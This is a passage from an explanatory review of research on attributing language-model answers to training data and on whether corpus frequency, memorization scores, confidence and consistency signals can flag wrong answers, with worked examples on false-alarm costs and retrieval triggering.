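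Small edits can also make exact search miss a document that is clearly the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the recurring names in fragments of computer code, as a programmer or a model might when adapting code, and then searched for the originals among 100,000 files. Their own method first selects 100 files that resemble the fragment overall, then ranks them by how many short character sequences they share with it. The score in the table is the average of 1/rank, as a percentage, so a method scores 100 if it always ranks the original first and 50 if it always ranks it second.

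| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Method of Gurioli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A short fragment seldom contains a changed name, so OLMoTrace can often match all of it. In a longer fragment, each changed name interrupts the match, and the pieces between the changes occur in many files. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the researchers seem to have scored their own method on a test in which they altered only half of the fragments. Still, the same problem would arise in prose if an editor changed the spelling of a name throughout a reprint.

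### Whether a matching document caused the answer

The OLMoTrace paper warns users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. A page might quote the sentence about Skerrow Point to correct it. The model might also have learned about the lightning from other documents and nothing from the 40 that match.

Counterfactual influence would measure what a document contributed, but even mathematical estimates that avoid retraining become impractical for large models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls the necessary calculation intractable at its scale. Its system instead retrieves the training passages most similar to the output, so these passages are also only candidates.

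In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) work backward from an answer to look for the training texts behind it. They adjust a model slightly to make the answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure how much these adjustments change the model's predictions of each training text. If an adjustment that affects the answer also changes the model's predictions of the Thornley Wick page, the answer and the page probably depend on some of the same parameters. The method did better than earlier ones on models with known training data, but Berdoz and colleagues still call finding the most influential training data an open problem.

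### When the corpus is not public

All of these searches need the model's training corpus, which the developers of most models do not release, even when they release the model. An outsider can search a public corpus instead. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for each of a set of trivia questions in five public collections. Ranking the questions by these counts gave very similar orders across the collections, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. For GPT-3, whose corpus was not public, they took the counts from a public collection and scaled them up to the estimated size of GPT-3's training data.

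Estimating a private corpus's count from a public sample works much better for common facts than for rare ones. If a public corpus contains a random 2% of the pages in a private one, a fact on 10,000 of the private pages will appear on about 200 of the public ones, and multiplying by 50 gives roughly the right number. A fact on a single private page has a 98% chance of being absent from the public corpus, which gives an estimate of zero, and a 2% chance of being present, which gives an estimate of 50. Neither estimate is close to the true count of one, and the proposed warning depends on small counts like this.

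Searching more of the web reduces this problem. *Infini-gram mini*, by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), offers a public search of 45.6 terabytes of text. About 28 terabytes come from three collections of web pages that the nonprofit Common Crawl gathered between January and March 2025. That is about 3% of the roughly one petabyte in Common Crawl's full archive. The count can still be too low, because a web collection lacks any books or private data that a developer used, or too high, because it includes pages that the developer filtered out. If the developer removed duplicates, a web search might find 38 copies of the agency's report when the model was trained on only one.

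If the model's parameters are public, they may contain some information about its training data. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) measured how well a simple formula reproduced a model's internal step from a subject to an answer, such as from a musician to an instrument. The formula tends to work better for facts that are common in the corpus. They trained a program on these measurements from OLMo to predict how often terms occur in the corpus of another model, GPT-J. For single terms, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for a program that always guessed the average.

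The warning depends on how often the subject and answer occur together, which the method estimated less reliably. For GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten for 76% of pairs, compared with 57% for guessing the average. When the researchers swapped the two models, the method reached 68% and guessing the average reached 67%. An estimate could also depend heavily on which fact they used. The program estimated 5,826 mentions of Princess Diana when they started from Prince William and 131 when they started from Prince Harry, while the true number was 27,094. The researchers also left out pairs that occurred only once, and an estimate within a factor of ten cannot distinguish one document from nine.

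Developers can count matching documents in their own corpora without publishing the text. Tools like OLMoTrace work for any model if the company that runs it has the full training data, and the company could release only the number of matching documents and groups. Building the index is the most demanding step. For OLMo 3's corpus of about 6 trillion tokens, Barmina and colleagues needed 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time and 52 terabytes of storage.

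## Whether memorization measures predict wrong answers

A language model assigns a probability to every word it writes, and anyone who can see these probabilities can use them as a rough warning of wrong answers. A measure of memorization is worth adding only if it finds wrong answers that the probabilities miss. Researchers have not tested verbatim recall in this way. The closest experiments count how often the wording of a question or answer occurs in the training corpus, which measures the model's exposure to the wording rather than its ability to recite it.

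A common score for such signals is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A signal with an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and one with an AUROC of 1 separates right from wrong answers perfectly.

### Counting the words in questions and answers

Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, used RedPajama-INCITE, open models from 2023 with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. They built a suffix array over the models' 1.3-trillion-token training corpus, excluding its books, and counted how often short strings of tokens from each question and answer appeared in it. The questions came from TriviaQA, NQ-Open (a set of search queries) and CoQA. The first two give the model no supporting text. CoQA provides a passage,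 and the answer is usually a few words copied from it.

Their simplest measure is the average count of all the strings of a given length. One question asks which two authors were responsible for the Communist Manifesto, "published on Feb 21, 1848". Among its three-token strings, "21, 1848" occurs about 4,600 times, "for the Communist" about 56,000 times, and "Manifesto", which the model splits into three tokens, about 1.6 million times. The average of about 559,000 comes almost entirely from "Manifesto" and would be much the same if no document named the authors.

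A second measure estimates how predictable the wording is. It divides the count of each string by the count of the same string without its last token, then averages the logarithms of these ratios.

The frequency of the question's wording had an AUROC of about 0.6 on the two sets without supporting text, but no measurable relation to accuracy on CoQA. The log-probability of the answer did better than the counts on all three sets. To test whether counts add anything to log-probability, Zhang and colleagues trained decision trees on samples in which half the answers were right. These trees sort answers with a short series of yes-or-no tests. The table shows the accuracy of trees with up to three tests in a row, for the larger model, with the standard deviation over five runs. It also gives the result of a single log-probability cutoff.

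| Question set | Log-probability, single cutoff | Log-probability, tree | Log-probability and raw counts, tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.762 ± 0.018 | 0.773 ± 0.026 | 0.781 ± 0.026 |
| NQ-Open | 0.642 ± 0.126 | 0.588 ± 0.076 | 0.727 ± 0.057 |
| CoQA | 0.697 ± 0.012 | 0.712 ± 0.012 | 0.728 ± 0.010 |

The trees with counts (last column) beat the trees without them by less than one percentage point on TriviaQA and by 14 points on NQ-Open. On NQ-Open, however, the tree without counts did worse than the single cutoff, and the tree with counts beat the cutoff by 8.5 points. The cutoff's accuracy also varied widely between runs. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 33 answers, where one answer changes accuracy by three points. The trees with counts also used the log-probability of the question, which may explain part of the gain.

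Other versions of the NQ-Open test gave mixed results. Replacing the raw counts with the predictability measure lowered the tree's accuracy to 0.552. When the researchers accepted answers that overlapped enough with the reference answer, instead of requiring an exact match, raw counts still raised accuracy for the larger model (from 0.501 to 0.610) but lowered it for the smaller model (from 0.602 to 0.551).

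Some of the errors that the counts caught were failures to answer rather than false claims. Asked when the Tower of London was finished, the model printed "Q:", the label that introduced each question in its prompt. One tree picked out 57 wrong outputs by their two-token score, and all the examples that Zhang and colleagues give from this group are failures to answer. A simple text filter could catch these without a search through a trillion tokens.

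Counts of exact wording also miss a lot of relevant text. About 44% of the five-token strings in the NQ-Open questions, and 55% of the key phrases that a language model extracted from those questions, never occur in the corpus. One of the missing phrases is "completion of tower of london", although the corpus surely contains documents about the Tower's construction. A low count is therefore weak evidence that the model being tested lacks information.

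Up to a certain frequency, more frequent answers were more often right, but very frequent ones were often wrong, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to memorized or templated text. On CoQA, common answers were much more likely to be right under exact-match scoring, but this relationship weakened under the looser standard.

### Common phrases in a chain of reasoning

In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed STIM, which scores each token of a model's written reasoning for the influence of common wording. They applied it to the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on four tasks: school mathematics problems, bare calculations, counting the items in a list and capitalizing book titles. Each task also had unusual versions, with rarer words, binary numbers or odd instructions. Accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 82.0%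 to 25.6% in the unusual versions.

For each token, STIM takes the 20 candidates that the model considered most probable at that point. It ranks them by the model's probabilities and again by how often they occur in a similar context in the corpus. The score is the correlation between the two rankings,

*ρ* = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of candidates and *d* is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. (This form of the formula assumes no ties.) A score of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and −1 that they are reversed.

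Suppose a model has just written "appearing" and the only candidates for the next token are 4, 5, 6 and 7. From most to least likely, the model ranks them 5, 4, 6, 7. Ranked by how often they follow "appearing" in the corpus, the order is 5, 6, 4, 7. The ranks of 4 and 6 each differ by one, so the score is 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8.

STIM calculates three such scores from different contexts:

- Local memorization uses the words immediately before the token, taking the longest run that occurs in the corpus together with it.
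- Mid-range memorization uses up to five influential tokens from earlier in the model's own answer, and counts how often each candidate occurs near them in the corpus.
- Long-range memorization does the same with tokens from the prompt.

In one counting problem, the model's output wrongly gave 5 as the number of times the fruit name "pitanga" appeared. The token "5" scored 0.81 for local memorization, 0.24 for mid-range and 0.03 for long-range, which suggests the model was following a common phrase instead of counting.

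Li and colleagues sampled 200 wrong answers for each task, in both ordinary and unusual versions. One model identified the first faulty step, and GPT-4o marked the wrong tokens in it. Local memorization had the highest of the three scores for 67% of the wrong tokens in ordinary mathematics problems, and for 44% to 66% in the other cases. But the researchers do not report the same shares for correct tokens. If local memorization also has the highest score for two-thirds of those, the 67% would reflect how the model writes in general rather than anything specific to its errors.

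They then tested whether the highest-scoring tokens in a faulty step were the wrong ones, using the largest of each token's three scores. Precision is the number of wrong tokens among the top *k*, divided by the smaller of *k* and the total number of wrong tokens in the step. Recall is the share of steps with at least one wrong token among the top *k*. If a step has two wrong tokens and only one is in the top three, precision is 0.5 and the step counts fully towards recall.

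| Tokens inspected per step | Precision, STIM | Precision, random choice | Recall, STIM | Recall, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 14.2% | 28.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 38.8% | 22.9% | 43.6% | 26.7% |
| 3 | 50.5% | 29.5% | 56.6% | 38.4% |

STIM was about twice as good as chance at identifying a wrong token on the first try. (Precision and recall should be equal by these definitions when *k* is 1, so differences of two or three points deserve little weight.) It could help a researcher who already knows which step is wrong, but a high score would be a misleading sign that a step is wrong. Correct steps had higher scores than faulty ones in the ordinary versions of the tasks, presumably because familiar patterns were useful there. Faulty steps scored higher only in the unusual versions.

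### Errors that come from common wording

Both experiments suggest that wrong answers can come from common text rather than a rare source. Suppose someone asks a model who paid for the footbridge at Thornley Wick, and it answers "the parish council" because many documents describe councils paying for bridges. The answer doesn't draw on the one page about Edith Marrable. A warning based on rare text would miss the error because the answer's wording is common in the corpus.

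The support for this is uneven. The frequent wrong answers in the RedPajama experiment include formatting failures such as "Q:", and the STIM experiments covered arithmetic and text manipulation, not questions about history or geography. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) provides better evidence about facts. It groups factual questions by how often the things named in the question and answer occur together. When this association was stronger, models were more confident and more consistent even when they were wrong. Every error detector tested got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than chance in the most strongly associated group. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) offers a mathematical account of how this could happen, in which a model chooses between candidates partly by how common they are in the corpus. The model can therefore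 choose a frequent association even when the prompt favors a rarer one.

These errors would be hard to catch by combining a frequency count with the model's confidence, because a strong association makes both look reassuring.

### Confidence and agreement between answers

Confidence is the baseline that memorization measures need to outperform, but it has serious weaknesses. *HACK* (2025) found that models were highly certain in 9–43% of their hallucinations about facts they knew, depending on the model, the prompt and how certainty was measured. The problem persists in newer models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), models judged whether text contained hallucinations and gave their confidence, which separated right judgments from wrong ones only moderately well. The GPT-6 models were more overconfident than the others.

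A tester without access to probabilities can ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *HalluScan* (2026) sorted 600 answers into eight equal groups by this kind of consistency score. The hallucination rate was 73% in the least consistent group and 36% in the most consistent one. The rate differed far more by subject, at 2.5% for commonsense questions and 93% for scientific ones. A detector, including one that counts rare words, can therefore seem to work on a mixed set of questions mainly because it picks out the difficult subjects.

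Even when a model answers a question correctly every time, its memory of the answer can be fragile. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that a model with 30 billion parameters had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they showed the model fake replies from other AI agents, all supporting the same wrong answer, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

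They propose checking related facts as well. If a model gives the right answer to the main question with frequency *p*, and the right answers to *m* related questions with frequencies *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, its score is

*p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*).

Suppose a model names Marrable every time. On three related questions, it always answers correctly that she was a clockmaker, answers correctly eight times in ten that a flood came before the bridge, and answers correctly only once in ten that the bridge replaced a ferry. Its score is 1 × (1 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3), or 0.43. An ordinary average of the three related answers would be 0.63, so this formula penalizes a single serious gap more heavily.

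Xu and colleagues report a real case of such a gap. Every time, a model answered that a railroad in Waldo County, Maine, started in Belfast, yet it also answered that Belfast was not in the county. When they added a misleading passage that placed Burnham Junction in the county, the model changed its answer to Burnham Junction.

The main experiment compared the 35% of consistently answered facts with the highest scores to the 35% with the lowest. In one test, the prompt again included misleading replies from other agents. Accuracy fell by 16.0% for high-scoring facts and 25.7% for low-scoring ones in Qwen2.5, and by 18.7% and 28.3% in OLMo 2. The low-scoring facts also tended to be more obscure. Their median popularity, as rated by another language model, was about 4 out of 10, compared with 7 for the high-scoring facts.

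Of the rival signals, Xu and colleagues' score is the closest to the idea behind thin grounding, that a model may hold a fact in isolation and lose it easily. But they did not count documents or test recitation, so they cannot say whether the isolated facts came from few sources. Their score also measures how firmly a model holds a true answer, so someone who doesn't know whether an answer is true cannot calculate it.

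A user can ask a model how confident it is instead of reading its probabilities. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the training text that influences these confidence statements. For each answer, they retrieved ten training examples that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a confidence score and the model's reply. They estimated each example's influence by comparing how training on it would change the model with how training on the confidence statement would change it.

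The researchers then compared each of the first ten examples with each of the second ten, and divided the number of comparisons that the subject-related example won by the number it lost. For OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, the ratio was 0.78, so text about the subject won only about 44% of the time. Some of the most influential examples shared only words such as "confidence" with the question. The ratio was 1.42 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and 1.16 for an older OLMo model of the same size, so the effect does not hold for every model.

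The result suggests that a model can learn how people express confidence without learning when it is justified. It does not show that the larger model's confidence was less accurate. The method also uses only 20 examples per answer. The ratios hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it could also mean that the ratio reflects the wording of the request more than the confidence the model expressed.

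Different signals may suit different errors. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that measures of uncertainty work best when a model wavers between answers, while outside evidence can reveal that the model lacks a fact. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) compared 14 methods and found that they mostly detect uncertainty the model already expresses, and have trouble with one type of confident error. A memorization measure would be most useful for those confident errors. To show that it works, a researcher would have to test it on wrong answers to which the model gave high probability, not on all wrong answers together.

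### The cost of false alarms

An informative signal can still produce mostly false alarms. If 200 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a flag that marks 60% of the wrong answers and 40% of the right ones will mark 120 wrong answers and 320 right ones. Its AUROC is 0.6, about the same as that of question frequency in the RedPajama experiment.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 320 | 440 |
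| Not flagged | 80 | 480 | 560 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged answers are wrong, compared with 14% of the others. Checking the 440 flagged answers would find 120 errors, 32 more than expected from checking 440 answers at random. As models improve, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged answers. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong and the flag's error rates stayed the same, it would mark 410 answers, and only 30 of those (7%) would be wrong.

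A system that withheld every flagged answer would lose 320 right answers to avoid 120 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 2.7 times (320/120) as much harm as a right answer does good. If it does more than 6 times (480/80) as much, the system should withhold the unflagged answers too. The flag therefore helps decide when to withhold an answer only if the ratio of harm to good is between 2.7 and 6. If the system instead showed a warning on each flagged answer, users would soon notice that nearly three-quarters of the warnings were false.

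The rate is acceptable when checking a flagged answer takes little effort. A developer who sent flagged answers to human checkers would find more errors per hour than by sending answers chosen at random. A chatbot could also look up a source before giving a flagged answer, and a needless lookup usually adds only a short delay.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses counts from the training corpus to decide when to look things up. It searches Wikipedia if the people and things named in a question occur fewer than 1,000 times on average in the corpus. As the model writes its answer, the system also checks each claim that connects two names. If the two names never occur within the same 1,000-token stretch of the corpus, the system looks up the claim and has the model rewrite the sentence.

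We can calculate from their results how well rarity alone separates right answers from wrong ones. Of 1,000 questions that required combining several facts, 751 were below the frequency cutoff. Without any lookups, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters got 614 of those wrong, along with 187 of the other 249. Rarity therefore flagged 77% of the wrong answers but also 69% of the right ones, which is worse than the flag in the example.

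The full system nevertheless raised accuracy from 20.1% to 32.7%, while the best of four systems that decide when to search from the model's internal signals reached 25.3%. Rarity can't explain much of this lead. With only the frequency check, the system reached 27.6%, compared with 23.7% for a simpler system that looked up every question once. The simpler system's lookups also helped on questions about common names, which the frequency check skips. Using the simpler system's results for rare-name questions and the results without lookups for the rest gives an accuracy of only about 22%, so the extra five points must come from some other difference between the systems.

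The check on pairs of names contributed more, and it caught some errors that the model was confident about. One question asked for the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. A rival system based on the model's own uncertainty did not flag an incorrect director. The pair check caught a different error, an invented mother whose name never occurred near the director's. The check caught 52% and 47% of sampled false sentences from two question sets. In most of the cases it missed, the names did occur together in the corpus but the model had the relationship wrong, so here too a familiar association hid the error. Min and colleagues do not report how many true sentences the check flagged.

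By default, this check looks only for claims with no support in the corpus, so one page that mentions both Edith Marrable and the footbridge would be enough for a claim about them to pass. Min and colleagues also tried a stricter rule, looking up any claim whose two names occurred together fewer than 20 times. Accuracy rose to 34.3%, and the average number of lookups per question rose from 2.61 to 3.23. The small gain suggests that claims with little support are sometimes worth checking, although the count includes copies and passages that mention both names for unrelated reasons.
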